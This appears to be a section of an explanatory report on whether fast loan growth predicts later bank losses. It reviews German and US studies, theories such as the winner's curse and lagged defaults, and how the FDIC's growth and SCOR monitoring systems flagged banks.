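Kick and colleagues compared these approaches using up to 2,361 German banks from 1999 to 2013. For the trend they used the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a common way for economists to separate a long-run path from shorter swings. If *y_t* is a bank's lending in quarter *t*, the filter chooses the trend values τ*_t* that minimise

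Σ (*y_t* − τ*_t*)² + λ Σ [(τ*_t*₊₁ − τ*_t*) − (τ*_t* − τ*_t*₋₁)]².

The sum on the left is large when the trend strays far from actual lending. The sum on the right is large when the trend bends sharply. The number λ sets how much a smooth trend matters relative to a close fit, and Kick and colleagues used 1,600, the usual choice for quarterly data. In terms of the amount of lending, a bank's excess growth is then

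100 × (*y_t* − τ*_t*) / τ*_t*,

or zero if lending is below trend. For Bank B, with loans of 112 and a trend of 103, that gives 8.7%. The example gets its trend by extending the bank's past pace, which is easier to follow but cruder than the filter.

The researchers then tested whether growth in each of the previous three years predicted a bank's write-offs, measured as the share of its loans that it gives up on. Besides raw growth and the trend gap, they tried flagging any bank whose growth was more than two standard deviations above the average for its type (private, savings or cooperative). Only a few per cent of banks grew that fast. The regressions control for factors including capital, pricing power and the regional economy.

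The table shows the change in write-offs, in percentage points, associated with each measure. The average write-off rate was 0.46%. An asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level.

| Measure of growth | One year earlier | Two years earlier | Three years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loan growth, per percentage point | −0.011* | −0.006* | +0.003* |
| Flag for growth far above similar banks | −0.088* | −0.053 | +0.045 |
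| Excess over own trend, per 1% | +0.025* | +0.016* | +0.020* |

Banks that had grown quickly in the past two years wrote off fewer loans than others, even if their growth was extreme by the standards of their peers, but banks that had risen above their own trend wrote off more. A bank at the 90th percentile of excess growth in all three years would have been between 2% and 4% above trend. The estimates imply that such a bank would have extra write-offs of about 0.18 percentage points, or two-fifths of the average rate.

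Banks above their trend were also more likely to run into more serious trouble, either needing support from their industry's insurance schemes or disappearing in a rescue merger. Neither raw growth nor the flag for extreme growth had a significant effect on those outcomes. Kick and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are unlikely to help supervisors identify weak banks.

That conclusion may be too strong. The estimate for raw growth turns positive at three years, the longest lag in the regression, and the Spanish studies found loan losses three to four years after the growth. The German measures of raw growth also cover only one year at a time. In the US data, loan growth over one year predicted later share returns poorly, while growth over three years gave clear results. Measuring growth over a longer period and waiting longer for losses to appear might have made the usual measures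 look better.

The trend gap worked less well for private commercial banks, where only the gap three years earlier had a clear effect on write-offs. The strong results come mainly from savings and cooperative banks, which make up more than 90% of the observations and mostly lend within their own districts.

### A trend that uses the future

A more serious problem with the German result is that a supervisor could not have calculated a bank's trend at the time. Kick and colleagues fitted each trend to the whole period from 1999 to 2013, so the trend for 2005 depends partly on what the bank did in 2006 and later.

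In a simplified example, two banks have identical lending for three years, then one continues to grow while the other shrinks.

| Loans ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 3 trend | Year 3 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank C | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 120 | 0% |
| Bank D | 100 | 110 | 120 | 110 | 100 | 108 | 11% |

Here the trend is the straight line that best fits all five years. Nobody could tell Banks C and D apart in year 3, yet this trend gives Bank D a large gap and Bank C none, because Bank D's later decline pulls its trend down and makes its earlier lending look excessive.

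Writing off a loan removes it from the books, so later write-offs can lower a bank's trend and help create the gap that seems to predict them. This may explain only part of the German result, because the Hodrick–Prescott filter is more flexible than a straight line and most lending doesn't end in a write-off. How large a part can't be determined from the study.

Kick and colleagues chose the full-period filter because economists who study national credit booms had found that it dated the booms better than a version using only past data. But the filter is least accurate at the end of a series, where it has no later observations to draw on, and a supervisor looking at this quarter's figures is always at that point. The study gives good grounds for thinking that troubled banks had departed from their usual path, but it does not show that anyone could have measured the departure in time.

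The US rankings do not have this problem because they use only growth up to the ranking date. The same-bank comparison in the first table gives some support to the German idea, since returns were lower after a bank's own periods of faster growth. That comparison also uses the bank's later history, but only to calculate its average return, not to decide whether it was growing fast.

### When a whole country's lending booms

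Comparing banks with their peers doesn't reveal risky growth when they are all expanding together. If every bank in a country raises its lending by 20%, none is growing unusually fast relative to the rest, even if they are all making bad loans. Fahlenbrach and colleagues remove the effect of such shared booms from their regressions to isolate what happens at individual banks. Germany is also a good place to study trouble at individual banks, because it had no national credit boom in the two decades before the study by Kick and colleagues. Evidence on national booms has to come from comparing countries and periods.

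Schularick and Taylor's *Credit Booms Gone Bust* (2012) studied 14 countries from 1870 to 2008 and found that rapid growth in bank lending made a financial crisis more likely in the following years. According to Fahlenbrach and colleagues, Baron and Xiong found that expansions in bank credit also predicted poor returns on bank shares in 20 developed countries from 1920 to 2012.

The signal becomes stronger when asset prices rise as well. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries since 1950. When credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over three years, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% in normal times, when neither had grown much.

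About 60% of these double booms were not followed by a crisis within three years. Even so, they were followed by a crisis far more often than fast growth at an individual bank was followed by failure, since roughly 98 of every 100 fast-growing banks were open five years later. This is partly because a crisis within three years is far more common for a country than failure is for a bank, and partly because the national signal combines two warnings. But the national estimate rests on a few dozen crises, many of which happened at about the same time, while the bank estimate rests on thousands of failures. Correia and colleagues report a typical AUC of 0.65 to 0.75 for national models, which is only moderately accurate.

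A national boom suggests that losses may be building up across the banking system, including at banks whose growth is normal compared with their competitors'. It can't show which banks are making the worst loans. Ranking banks by growth can help identify them, but some bank will always rank first, even when few losses are building up.

Under the international Basel standards, regulators already consult a national trend gap, the credit-to-GDP gap, when deciding whether banks should hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. Kick and colleagues wrote in 2015 that supervisors had no comparable measure for judging when a single bank's lending had become excessive.

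## Why does fast growth lead to losses that the accounts do not yet show?

Economists have proposed several explanations for why a fast-growing bank's new loans are worse than its old ones, and for why the losses take so long to appear. More than one can apply to the same bank.

### Selection: borrowers whom other banks refused

A bank that wants to lend much more than last year has to attract borrowers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere or received no loan. It can charge less than its rivals or accept applicants they turned down. Both expose it to the winner's curse, the tendency in auctions for the winning bidder to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

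*The Winner's Curse in Banking* (Shaffer, 1997) models loan applicants who are refused by one bank and then apply to another. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, half of them good risks and half bad, and every bank judges an applicant correctly 90% of the time.

| | Good applicants | Bad applicants | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Bad share of loans made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bank | 500 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
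| Second bank | 50 | 450 | 45 | 45 | 50% |

The second bank is just as careful as the first, but half its loans go to bad risks because the first bank has already taken most of the good ones. In general, if a share *g* of the original applicants are good, and banks recognise good applicants with probability *p* and bad ones with probability *q*, the ratio of good to bad among people refused *n* times is

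*g*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* / [(1 − *g*)*qⁿ*].

Each further refusal multiplies the ratio by (1 − *p*)/*q*, which is one-ninth in the example. In a town with 20 such banks, a bad applicant who tries them all has an 88% chance of getting a loan from at least one.

A newly opened bank should suffer most, because it faces a backlog of people every other local bank has refused. Shaffer tested this on US commercial banks from 1986 to 1995, using almost half a million quarterly observations. The table shows how far new banks' net charge-offs (loans written off, minus later recoveries) differed from the normal rate. The figures for years 2 and 10 are not statistically significant.

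| Age of bank (years) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in charge-off rate | −60% | −20% | +97% | +81% | +85% | +102% | +56% | +37% | +40% | +28% |

Inexperience could produce the same pattern. Shaffer thinks it is unlikely to be the full explanation, because regulators will not charter a new bank unless it has experienced people in key positions.

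He also looked at nearly 3,000 established banks in 1990 and found higher charge-offs in cities with more banks. Going from five banks to six raised the charge-off rate by about 0.03 percentage points, against an average of about 1%. The effect appeared in commercial loans but not in consumer loans. That fits the theory, because consumer lenders often rely on the same credit-bureau data. If every bank makes the same mistakes, a refused applicant gains nothing by trying another.

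Beyhaghi, Fracassi and Weitzner (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Corporate Loan Markets*, found similar results using large US banks' confidential reports to the Federal Reserve. In counties with more banks, companies paid higher interest rates and the banks estimated a higher chance of default. They also tested the theory using a 2016 change in regulation, when regulators imposed extra capital requirements on the largest banks. Those banks then cut their lending, so a refusal from one of them became a weaker sign that a borrower was a bad risk. Interest rates and estimated default risk fell in the counties where those banks had been most active, as the theory predicts.

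Both studies test the effect of the number of banks in a market, so applying them to a single bank's growth requires assuming that a fast-growing bank accepts more of the applicants other banks refused. This is plausible, but neither study follows refused applicants to fast-growing banks. If those banks accepted no more of them than other banks do, this explanation would fail. The merger results of Fahlenbrach and colleagues give it some indirect support, because the loans that did badly were those a bank had made itself, not those another bank had chosen.

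Growth through lower prices is harder to detect. Fahlenbrach and colleagues argue that fast-growing banks can't simply have charged equally safe borrowers less, because their profits would have fallen at once. Their profits were higher at first, by 0.21% of assets. But most of that difference could have come from lower provisions, which added about 0.25% of assets to pre-tax profit at a bank with two-thirds of its assets in loans. Low provisions could therefore have hidden a thinner margin on each loan, and Foos and colleagues did find lower relative interest income at fast-growing banks.

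### Delay: growth lowers the bad-loan ratio before raising it

New loans rarely default right away, so new lending increases a bank's total loans immediately but its bad loans only later. This lowers the bad-loan ratio at first, because the ratio is bad loans divided by all loans.

A hypothetical bank has $100 million of loans, of which $2 million, or 2%, are bad. Its total loans grow by 50% a year for two years, to $225 million. None of the new loans has failed yet, so the share of bad loans falls to 2/225, or 0.9%. Then 6% of the $125 million of new loans fail, which adds $7.5 million of bad loans and raises the share to 9.5/225, or 4.2%.

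The table shows this bank year by year, along with two variations. The assumptions are that loans that fail do so two years after the bank makes them, that bad loans stay on the books, and that no more of the original loans go bad.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total loans ($ million) | 100 | 150 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| Bad loans ($ million) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9.5 |
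| **Bad-loan ratio** | **2.0%** | **1.3%** | **0.9%** | **2.2%** | **4.2%** |
| Ratio if only 2% of new loans fail | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Ratio if 6% fail but the bank keeps growing by 50% a year | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 1.9% |

In the last row the bank has the same $9.5 million of bad loans in year 4, but its ratio is still below where it started. While the bank keeps growing this fast, a supervisor who watches only the ratio sees little wrong. The losses become obvious when growth stops, which can make it look as if the slowdown caused them.

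If the new loans are no worse than the old ones, as in the fourth row, the ratio falls and then returns to 2%. The delay before losses appear therefore explains the early fall, but in this example the ratio later rises above 2% only if the new loans are worse.

Real loans complicate this, because the risk of default can vary with a loan's age. If loans are most likely to fail three to six years after a bank makes them, a bank with mostly loans of that age will have high losses even if it lent as carefully as other banks. This could explain part of the pattern at Shaffer's new banks. A better test would compare loans made in the same year by fast-growing and slow-growing banks, when the loans are the same age. Fahlenbrach and colleagues could not do this because they had only bank-level accounts.

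### Optimism: too little set aside at first

Bankers and investors could easily allow for the delay between new lending and the losses on it. If they did, the losses would not surprise them. According to the optimism explanation, they are surprised because they underestimate how many of the new loans will fail.

Kick and colleagues also call their theory a winner's curse, but in their model the problem is a bank's own estimate of risk rather than a queue of refused applicants. Each bank *i* estimates the general level of risk in the loan market as

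*s_i* = *s* + ε*_i*,

where *s* is the true level and ε*_i* is an error that averages zero across banks. Banks that underestimate the risk expect higher profits and lend more. Suppose the true default rate is 4% and three banks estimate it at 2%, 4% and 6%. The banks are right on average, but the one that expects 2% grows fastest, and it will also tend to set aside too little for losses.

Over-optimism can explain the losses of fast-growing banks only if many banks don't correct for it enough. A bank might realise that its rapid growth is a sign it has been too optimistic, and lower its expectations. Kick and colleagues reply that if every bank lowers its expectations by the same amount, the most optimistic bank will still lend most. That explains which bank grows fastest, but not why its loans lose money, because banks that corrected fully would not, on average, lose more than they expected.

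This theory fits the pattern at fast-growing banks, where profits are high and provisions low at first, and both later reverse. Fahlenbrach and colleagues show that the change is gradual. Relative to slow-growing banks, fast-growing banks' provisions rose by 0.23% of loans in the first year after the growth period, 0.18% in the second and 0.12% in the third, while their profits fell by 0.32% of assets over the three years. If managers had understood the risk and provided for it fully, provisions would have been high from the start.

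However, low provisions are imperfect evidence of what managers believed. For most of the period studied, US accounting rules generally required banks to wait until a loss was probable before providing for it, so a manager who expected trouble in three years could not book the whole loss immediately.

Stock analysts faced no such restriction, but they were slow to lower their expectations. At first, they forecast that long-term earnings would grow 1.9 percentage points a year faster at fast-growing banks than at slow-growing ones. This forecast gap was still 1.7 points after one year and 1.2 points after three, although the fast growers' profits had by then fallen below those of the slow growers.

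The analysts' mistakes show that outsiders were surprised, but managers may have known more. Fahlenbrach and colleagues give two explanations other than honest optimism. Executives may have understood the risks and hidden them to improve short-term results, or they may have rewarded loan officers for growth, and the officers then took risks the executives couldn't see. The researchers say they cannot fully separate these explanations.

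Banks' internal estimates of the probability that a loan will default could narrow the possible explanations. Beyhaghi and colleagues had these estimates for each bank and found that they predicted later defaults. If fast-growing banks' estimates proved too low, that would suggest optimism or risks that loan officers had concealed. If the estimates were accurate but provisions were low, that would suggest concealment by executives or an effect of the accounting rules.

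### Lending standards and memory

Banks can also loosen their lending standards. Raghuram Rajan, in *Why Bank Credit Policies Fluctuate* (1994), attributes this to managers' short-term incentives. A new loan brings in fees immediately, but if it goes bad, the losses come later. Rajan also argues that managers follow other banks' lending policies, because a manager looks worse if only his bank does badly than if every bank does.

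Allen Berger and Gregory Udell propose an "institutional memory hypothesis" in a 2004 paper of that name. They suggest that in the years after a wave of bad loans, the staff who remember it leave or forget, and the bank becomes less skilled at dealing with troubled borrowers. Fahlenbrach and colleagues report that Berger and Udell's study of US banks from 1980 to 2000 found that a bank's commercial lending grew faster the longer it had been since its last loan bust. That fits the hypothesis, but lending might also speed up because heavy losses leave a bank with little capital to lend against, and it can lend more as it rebuilds that capital. The evidence for forgetting would be more convincing if the effect were strongest at banks where most of the experienced loan officers had left.

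Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Robert Marquez's *Lending Booms and Lending Standards* (2006) offers a theory of why banks screen borrowers less when demand for loans rises, without assuming that anyone forgets anything. Many applicants are then new to the market, so a smaller share of them have been refused elsewhere. Banks worry less about lending to applicants other banks have rejected, so screening becomes less valuable and they do less of it.

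This makes the problem of refused applicants milder in a boom and worse in a slump. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene describe how banks screen more strictly in a downturn and refuse more people, so each bank is more likely to meet applicants whom others have rejected, and tightens further in response. The winner's curse from refused applicants therefore can't easily explain why banks make their worst loans in national booms, although it could still explain why one bank does worse than its neighbours.

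Theories in which the whole market relaxes its standards together help explain why national credit booms end badly. Kick and colleagues report that Jiménez and Saurina found that lower standards during booms were the main driver of excessive credit growth in Spain. But a change common to all banks can't explain the differences that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found between banks in the same year. Berger and Udell's hypothesis can explain those differences, because one bank's last bust may be more recent than another's.

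### Staff and controls that grow more slowly than lending

A bank can double its loans faster than it can train people to assess them. If 20 loan officers who handled 1,000 applications a year must now handle 2,000, each application gets half the time. The people who check the officers' decisions, monitor existing borrowers and chase late payments also have more to do. If overstretched staff are the cause of the losses, growth should do little harm at banks that hire and train people before they expand.

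The available evidence on staffing doesn't support this explanation. Among Shaffer's established banks, those with more employees per dollar of assets had higher charge-offs. Kick and colleagues found no clear relation between a bank's staffing and write-offs across its total lending. In one of their models of each bank's three largest areas of lending, more staff was associated with lower write-offs at cooperative banks but higher write-offs at savings banks.

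These are poor tests, though, because both studies included staffing only as a control variable. The number of employees includes people who don't assess loans, and a bank that makes many small, risky loans needs more staff for each dollar it lends. Neither study measured whether the number of skilled reviewers kept up with the number of new loans, which is what this explanation depends on.

### Easy funding

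A bank needs money to lend to keep growing. Noncore funding lets it grow faster than its ordinary deposits do, and deposit insurance removes most depositors' reason to worry about how it uses their money. A bank that is making bad loans can therefore keep expanding, which keeps its bad-loan ratio low, as in the last row of the earlier table.

Correia and colleagues find that failing banks rely increasingly on noncore funding in the years before they fail, and that in modern failures deposits fell by only about 2% just before failure, far less than before deposit insurance. But insurance can't be the only reason failing banks keep their funding for so long. Even before it existed, many failures could be predicted from published accounts well in advance, which suggests that depositors with money at risk were slow to act on the information.

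Easy funding explains how a bank can keep growing, but not why its loans are bad, since a bank with excellent borrowers may also need wholesale funding. Distress can also be the cause of heavy borrowing rather than the result, because a bank in trouble may borrow expensively to replace deposits it has lost. Noncore funding is probably financing the growth if it rises during the boom, but it is more likely a symptom of distress if it rises only after assets begin to shrink.

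### Which explanations the data can separate

Fast-growing banks did worse even outside recessions, which is fairly strong evidence that bad luck in the wider economy isn't the whole explanation. The evidence is also fairly strong that outsiders failed to anticipate the poor results, because share prices did not already reflect the risk and analysts had to keep lowering their forecasts.

Kick and colleagues conclude that the losses came from lending to worse borrowers rather than from charging sound borrowers more than they could repay. If overcharging had been the cause, banks with more power to set prices should have had more write-offs. In their data, those banks generally had fewer, except at very high levels of that power. They also infer that the banks must have been too optimistic, because they see no other explanation consistent with rational behaviour. That inference goes too far,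 since a loan officer paid for volume, or a manager who wants a good year before changing jobs, can rationally make the same bad loans.

It is much harder to tell from the data why a bank accepted worse borrowers. Its accounts show the same pattern, growth followed by more bad loans, whether it took on applicants other banks had refused, loosened its standards or overworked its staff. Separating these causes would require records of individual applications, including where else each person had applied, who assessed the application and how long that took.

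Supervisors can use fast growth as a signal without settling why it leads to losses, as long as the pattern continues. But if the cause is unknown, the signal may stop working without warning when conditions change. The pattern is absent from early US data, which suggests that this can happen.

### When growth is informative

These explanations and the evidence for them suggest when growth can work as an early warning. The conditions below are general enough to test outside banking.

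1. Harm follows growth after a delay, and the delay is regular enough for people to learn it. If harm appeared at once, they could measure it directly and would not need growth as a signal. For banks the delay is usually several years.

2. What an organisation adds is worse, on average, than what it already had. Without this, fast growth doesn't predict a higher rate of trouble. The test is to compare new and old additions at the same age. Growth can also bring benefits alongside the harm. Braun, Marcet and Raddatz, in *The good, the bad, and the not-so-ugly of credit booms*, find that booms make it easier for firms to get finance but also send more capital to the wrong places.

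3. The usual measures of quality stay normal or improve during the growth, as the bad-loan ratio does. If those measures deteriorate promptly, growth adds little to them.

4. Checks fall behind the growth, or the people who carry them out share the organisation's optimism or benefit from its expansion. An organisation that strengthens its checks first should be able to grow quickly with less harm. The banking evidence for this condition is weak.

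5. Money or other support keeps arriving whether or not the new activity is sound. If backers notice problems early and withdraw, growth stops before much harm can build up.

6. Growth means more when it comes from organisations that are already weak or know the market less well. *The Riskiness of Credit Origins and Downside Risks to Economic Activity* (2024), a study of banks in 42 countries, measures how much of a country's credit growth came from its riskier banks. A higher share predicted a greater risk of poor economic growth, even after the researchers controlled for total credit growth. UNSW BusinessThink's *Foreign banks and credit booms* reports a related finding from 64 banking crises between 1986 and 2016, in which credit growth driven by foreign lenders and banks with small market shares signalled a higher risk of crisis.

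7. Observers know what normal growth looks like, either from similar organisations or from the same organisation's past. If everyone grows at the same exceptional rate, comparing them with each other reveals nothing.

8. There are enough past cases, with and without trouble, to check whether the signal works. Bank researchers have thousands of failures to study, and even so they can estimate the effect of growth only roughly.

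## How do bank supervisors watch for fast growth, and what have they missed?

Examiners visit each US bank every 12 to 18 months and rate it from 1 (sound in every respect) to 5 (extremely unsafe). The rating is called CAMELS, after the six things they assess: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A bank can change a lot between visits, so supervisors also run models on the accounts that banks file every quarter. Since the mid-1980s, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many US banks, has had a model for detecting fast growth.

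### The Growth Monitoring System

*Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, a chapter in the FDIC's 1997 history of the banking crises of the 1980s, explains how this model, the Growth Monitoring System (GMS), worked at the time. GMS used the growth rates of total assets and of loans, along with three ratios to total assets: loans plus securities with at least five years to run, volatile liabilities (mainly large time deposits and borrowed money), and equity. It measured both the level of each ratio and its change over the quarter.

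The system divided banks into 25 peer groups by size, location and number of branches. It ranked each bank against its peers on every measure, then combined the percentile ranks into a score. The table shows the FDIC's example of a fast-growing bank.

| Measure | Rank for change | Rank for level | 60% of change + 40% of level | Final weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 98 | not used | 58.8 | 0.67 | 39.4 |
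| Loans | 99 | not used | 59.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Loans and long-term securities / assets | 98 | 82 | 91.6 | 0.11 | 10.1 |
| Volatile liabilities / assets | 96 | 86 | 92.0 | 0.11 | 10.1 |
| Equity / assets | 98 | 85 | 92.8 | 0.11 | 10.2 |
| **Score** | | | | | **69.8** |

Asset growth supplies more than half of the score and loan growth has no weight, a choice the system's manual did not explain. FDIC researchers tested how well all eight measures predicted rating downgrades over a three-year lag, and found that loan growth was significantly related to downgrades but asset growth was not. Later work on share returns by Fahlenbrach and colleagues also supports loan growth as the better warning sign.

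In 1997 the system compared the scores of banks whose assets and loans had grown by at least 5% in a quarter, and flagged those at or above the 95th percentile. The cutoff later rose to the 98th growth percentile, according to *FDIC's Controls Related to the Offsite Review List* (2009), an audit by the agency's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). Banks at or above that cutoff went on a quarterly review list. The list covered only banks rated 1 or 2, because weaker banks already receive close attention.

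A percentile rule keeps supervisors' workload steady, but it ignores banks' absolute growth rates. Like other peer comparisons, it therefore works poorly when lending is booming across a whole country.

The FDIC has added other measures that partly fill this gap. FDIC OIG's *Offsite Reviews of 1- and 2-Rated Institutions* (2019) describes a separate check triggered when any bank's assets grow by more than 15% in one quarter. Another tool adds up growth scores over 20 quarters to find banks that keep growing quickly.

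### SCOR, a model of current weakness

The same review list draws on SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating), which predicts whether examiners will soon downgrade a bank. SCOR uses 12 items from a bank's accounts, each as a percentage of assets, including equity, overdue loans, provisions and income, but no growth rate (Collier, Forbush and colleagues, 2003, *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring*). Every quarter, the FDIC fits a formula relating the past year's examination ratings to banks' accounts from a year earlier, then applies it to the latest accounts.

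SCOR estimates each bank's probability of receiving each rating. In one hypothetical example, a bank has a 36.5% chance of a 3, a 4.9% chance of a 4 and a 0.4% chance of a 5. Its chance of being downgraded from a 1 or 2 to a 3 or worse is therefore 41.8%.

Whether that bank gets a review depends partly on how busy the reviewers are. The cutoff was 30% in 1999, but the FDIC raised it to 35% because the lower cutoff was producing too many reviews. By the period the 2019 OIG review covers, it was 50%. The hypothetical bank would have received a review in 2003 but not in 2017.

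Collier and colleagues tested the model on past examinations, using accounts filed four to six months earlier. The totals below are sums of their yearly results.

| | 1986–1992 | 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks downgraded to 3 or worse | 5,045 | 2,117 |
| Banks flagged | 7,255 | 1,367 |
| Flagged and downgraded | 2,858 | 338 |
| Share of downgrades caught | 57% | 16% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 39% | 25% |

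SCOR predicted downgrades much better during the banking crisis than in the calmer years that followed. In good times, examiners more often downgrade a bank for weak controls or loose lending standards, which may not yet have affected its accounts. A fast-growing bank can easily have both problems and still score well on SCOR, because new loans lower the share of its loans that are overdue. The FDIC therefore runs another version, SCOR-Lag, which adjusts the ratios for rapid growth.

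Loan growth was also tested as an addition to SCOR, but it did not consistently improve the model. This is weak evidence against growth as an early signal, because the main test covered only the next four to six months. That close to distress, losses from an earlier boom would often already be visible in the accounts.

### How growth performed in the 1980s

The FDIC's researchers compared GMS scores from December 1984 with later failures. For each group of failed banks, the table shows the share that had scored in the highest tenth and the share that had scored in the lowest tenth. If the score had no predictive value, each share would be about 10%.

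| When the banks failed | Number of failures | From the highest-scoring tenth | From the lowest-scoring tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 108 | 8% | 39% |
| 2 years later | 137 | 4% | 19% |
| 3 years later | 178 | 21% | 13% |
| 4 years later | 182 | 20% | 9% |
| 5 years later | 184 | 22% | 7% |
| More than 5 years later | 350 | 20% | 8% |

Slow-growing banks are more likely to fail during the first two years, but after that fast-growing banks are at higher risk. Correia and colleagues later found the same reversal in a much longer record. The tenth of banks with the highest scores had about twice its proportional share of failures from the third year on, but 87% of the banks in that group had not failed by 1995.

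The scores predicted failure less reliably when the researchers added them to a model that already included capital, overdue loans, earnings and examination ratings. High scores from earlier years only sometimes predicted failure.

Another test compared growth with other signs of risk. It ranked banks in five years and looked at which ones failed four or five years later. The next table shows the share of failures that came from the top fifth of banks on each measure, calculated from the paper's counts. A measure with no predictive value would score about 20%.

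| Year of ranking | Failures 4–5 years later | Highest loans / assets | Fastest loan growth | Fastest asset growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 184 | 48% | 46% | 36% |
| 1982 | 291 | 55% | 42% | 29% |
| 1984 | 332 | 57% | 40% | 40% |
| 1986 | 253 | 57% | 36% | 40% |
| 1988 | 133 | 54% | 47% | 49% |
| **All five** | **1,193** | **55%** | **41%** | **38%** |

Growth was informative in every year, but the share of a bank's assets held in loans was more informative. This may be partly because that share reflects years of lending decisions, while the growth rates cover only the past year. The results probably somewhat overstate how well all three measures work, because the sample excluded new banks, banks that merged, and banks that failed before or after the study period.

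Combining measures caught more failures but raised many more false alarms. For 1988, the researchers could identify 80% of later failures by flagging banks with a high loan share or a risky level of profitability. This rule flagged 3,793 banks, or 35% of the total, and about 97% of them survived. The measures that best supplemented the loan share also changed from year to year, so a combination that worked for one group of banks might not work for the next.

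### Why failures are hard to foresee

The accounts of healthy banks and future failures can look much alike. The FDIC researchers compared banks that failed in 1986 or 1987 with banks that survived. In 1982, the future failures were still making good profits, and their equity averaged 8.3% of assets, against 8.8% for the survivors. Their assets were growing by 13.9% a year, only slightly faster than the survivors' 12.1%. By 1986, the future failures' assets were shrinking by 5.5% a year.

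One regulator told the researchers that a typical failure has three stages. First, the bank lends rapidly with weak controls for up to two years, and its managers answer questions about this by pointing to their excellent earnings. Loan problems then build up for another year or two while one-off income props up profits. The final crisis may last a year and end in either failure or recovery. Supervisors have to intervene in the first stage to prevent the bad loans, when false alarms are most common.

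Whether a risky bank fails also depends on events outside its accounts, such as changes in property markets, interest rates or the wider economy. A model fitted to past failures relies on these changes affecting banks in much the same way again.

Supervisors who use models can also end up doing fewer of the bank examinations that the models rely on. After the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, introduced computer monitoring in 1975, the number of examinations fell from 5,426 in 1976 to 2,886 in 1977. A new policy of longer gaps between visits caused most of the drop. In the early 1980s, regulators used the new systems to help justify examining banks less often. But examiners push banks to recognise losses promptly, and without that pressure the accounts used in the models become less accurate.

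### What happened after a flag

A flag from GMS or SCOR leads to a desk review, in which an FDIC case manager looks at the bank's accounts and past examinations and may contact its managers. The case manager can then move up an examination, arrange a shorter visit or keep the existing plan. The FDIC allows three and a half months from the date of the accounts to finish the review, and another two months to start any visit. This timetable is tolerable when the signal comes years before distress, though it is slow for a bank already in crisis.

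The OIG's 2009 audit found that staff were carrying out this procedure. It sampled 60 of the 577 banks on the December 2007 list, and all 60 had received a review. The list itself missed many banks that got into trouble:

- Of 20 failed banks that had held a rating of 1 or 2 between 2001 and mid-2008, 13 were not on the list in the four quarters before their downgrade.
- Of 223 banks whose ratings fell by two or more steps between 2002 and 2007, 151 were not on the list in the preceding four quarters.

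FDIC officials replied that fraud had contributed to seven of the 13 missed failures, and that no model can detect losses in falsified accounts. They had also been watching an eighth bank through a separate programme for large banks. Excluding those eight, the list caught seven of 12 failures.

The four-quarter window makes this a poor test of growth as an early warning. Suppose GMS flagged a bank in 2004, its growth then slowed, and examiners downgraded it in 2007. The audit would count that bank as missed, even though GMS was built to give that kind of early warning. The OIG also did not report results for GMS separately from SCOR, so we can't tell from its figures how well the growth flag worked.

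The FDIC OIG review of 2019 found that case managers completed 1,665 reviews of banks that the models had flagged between the end of 2014 and the end of 2017. Only 47 of these reviews, or 3%, changed how the FDIC supervised the bank. Over the same period, examiners downgraded 244 banks from 1 or 2 to 3 or 4. The models identified 67 of them, and other lists and regional offices picked up another 27. Nobody had selected the remaining 150 for review.

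An excessive growth strategy contributed to only 11 of the 150 missed downgrades, compared with 72 for weak management and 53 for weak loan administration. A better measure of growth would probably have caught few of them.

Case managers spent much of their time on repeated flags. On the list in at least seven of the 13 quarters were 128 banks, which accounted for 1,204 reviews, nearly three-quarters of the total. Seven of those reviews led to a recommendation for a visit or an early examination. Case managers said that GMS often listed these banks because of noncore funding or growth in a new type of asset, and 22 of the 32 interviewed wanted to drop repeat cases with no new concern. Senior managers objected that GMS has a three-year horizon, so a bank that stays among the fastest growers should still be reviewed. The OIG agreed with the senior managers and recommended more training for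 the case managers.

Both sides had a point. A bank that has grown quickly for three years is more worrying than one that has done so for a quarter, but a reviewer who found nothing wrong last quarter will probably find nothing new in the same figures. An earlier OIG audit, from 2002, had found that case managers rarely responded to SCOR flags except by referring to a past, current or future examination.

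The reviews may have been worthwhile even though few led to action. Some case managers said a first review might take 12 hours. Even if every review took that long, the 1,665 reviews would have needed only about 20,000 hours, or roughly three full-time staff over the period. The reviews led to 21 early visits or examinations. Examiners found problems in all 21 cases, and later examinations showed that the banks had made improvements. But there was no comparison group, so some of those banks might have improved anyway after their next scheduled examination.

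### Charging banks for growth

The FDIC also considers growth when it sets the premiums banks pay for deposit insurance. For small banks insured for at least five years, the FDIC's *Assessments*, a 2016 rule, ties the premium to a statistical estimate of the bank's chance of failing within three years. LegalFix's *§ 327.16*, a copy of the regulation, lists the inputs as seven financial ratios and a weighted average of the bank's CAMELS component ratings.

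One of the financial measures is asset growth over the past year, adjusted for mergers. Only growth above 10% counts, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile:

growth measure = max(0, one-year asset growth − 10%).

A bank that grows by 8% therefore scores zero, and the example bank from the start, which grew by 26%, scores 16. ABA Banking Journal (2016), a trade publication for bankers, welcomed the 10% allowance because it meant fewer banks would pay more for healthy growth.

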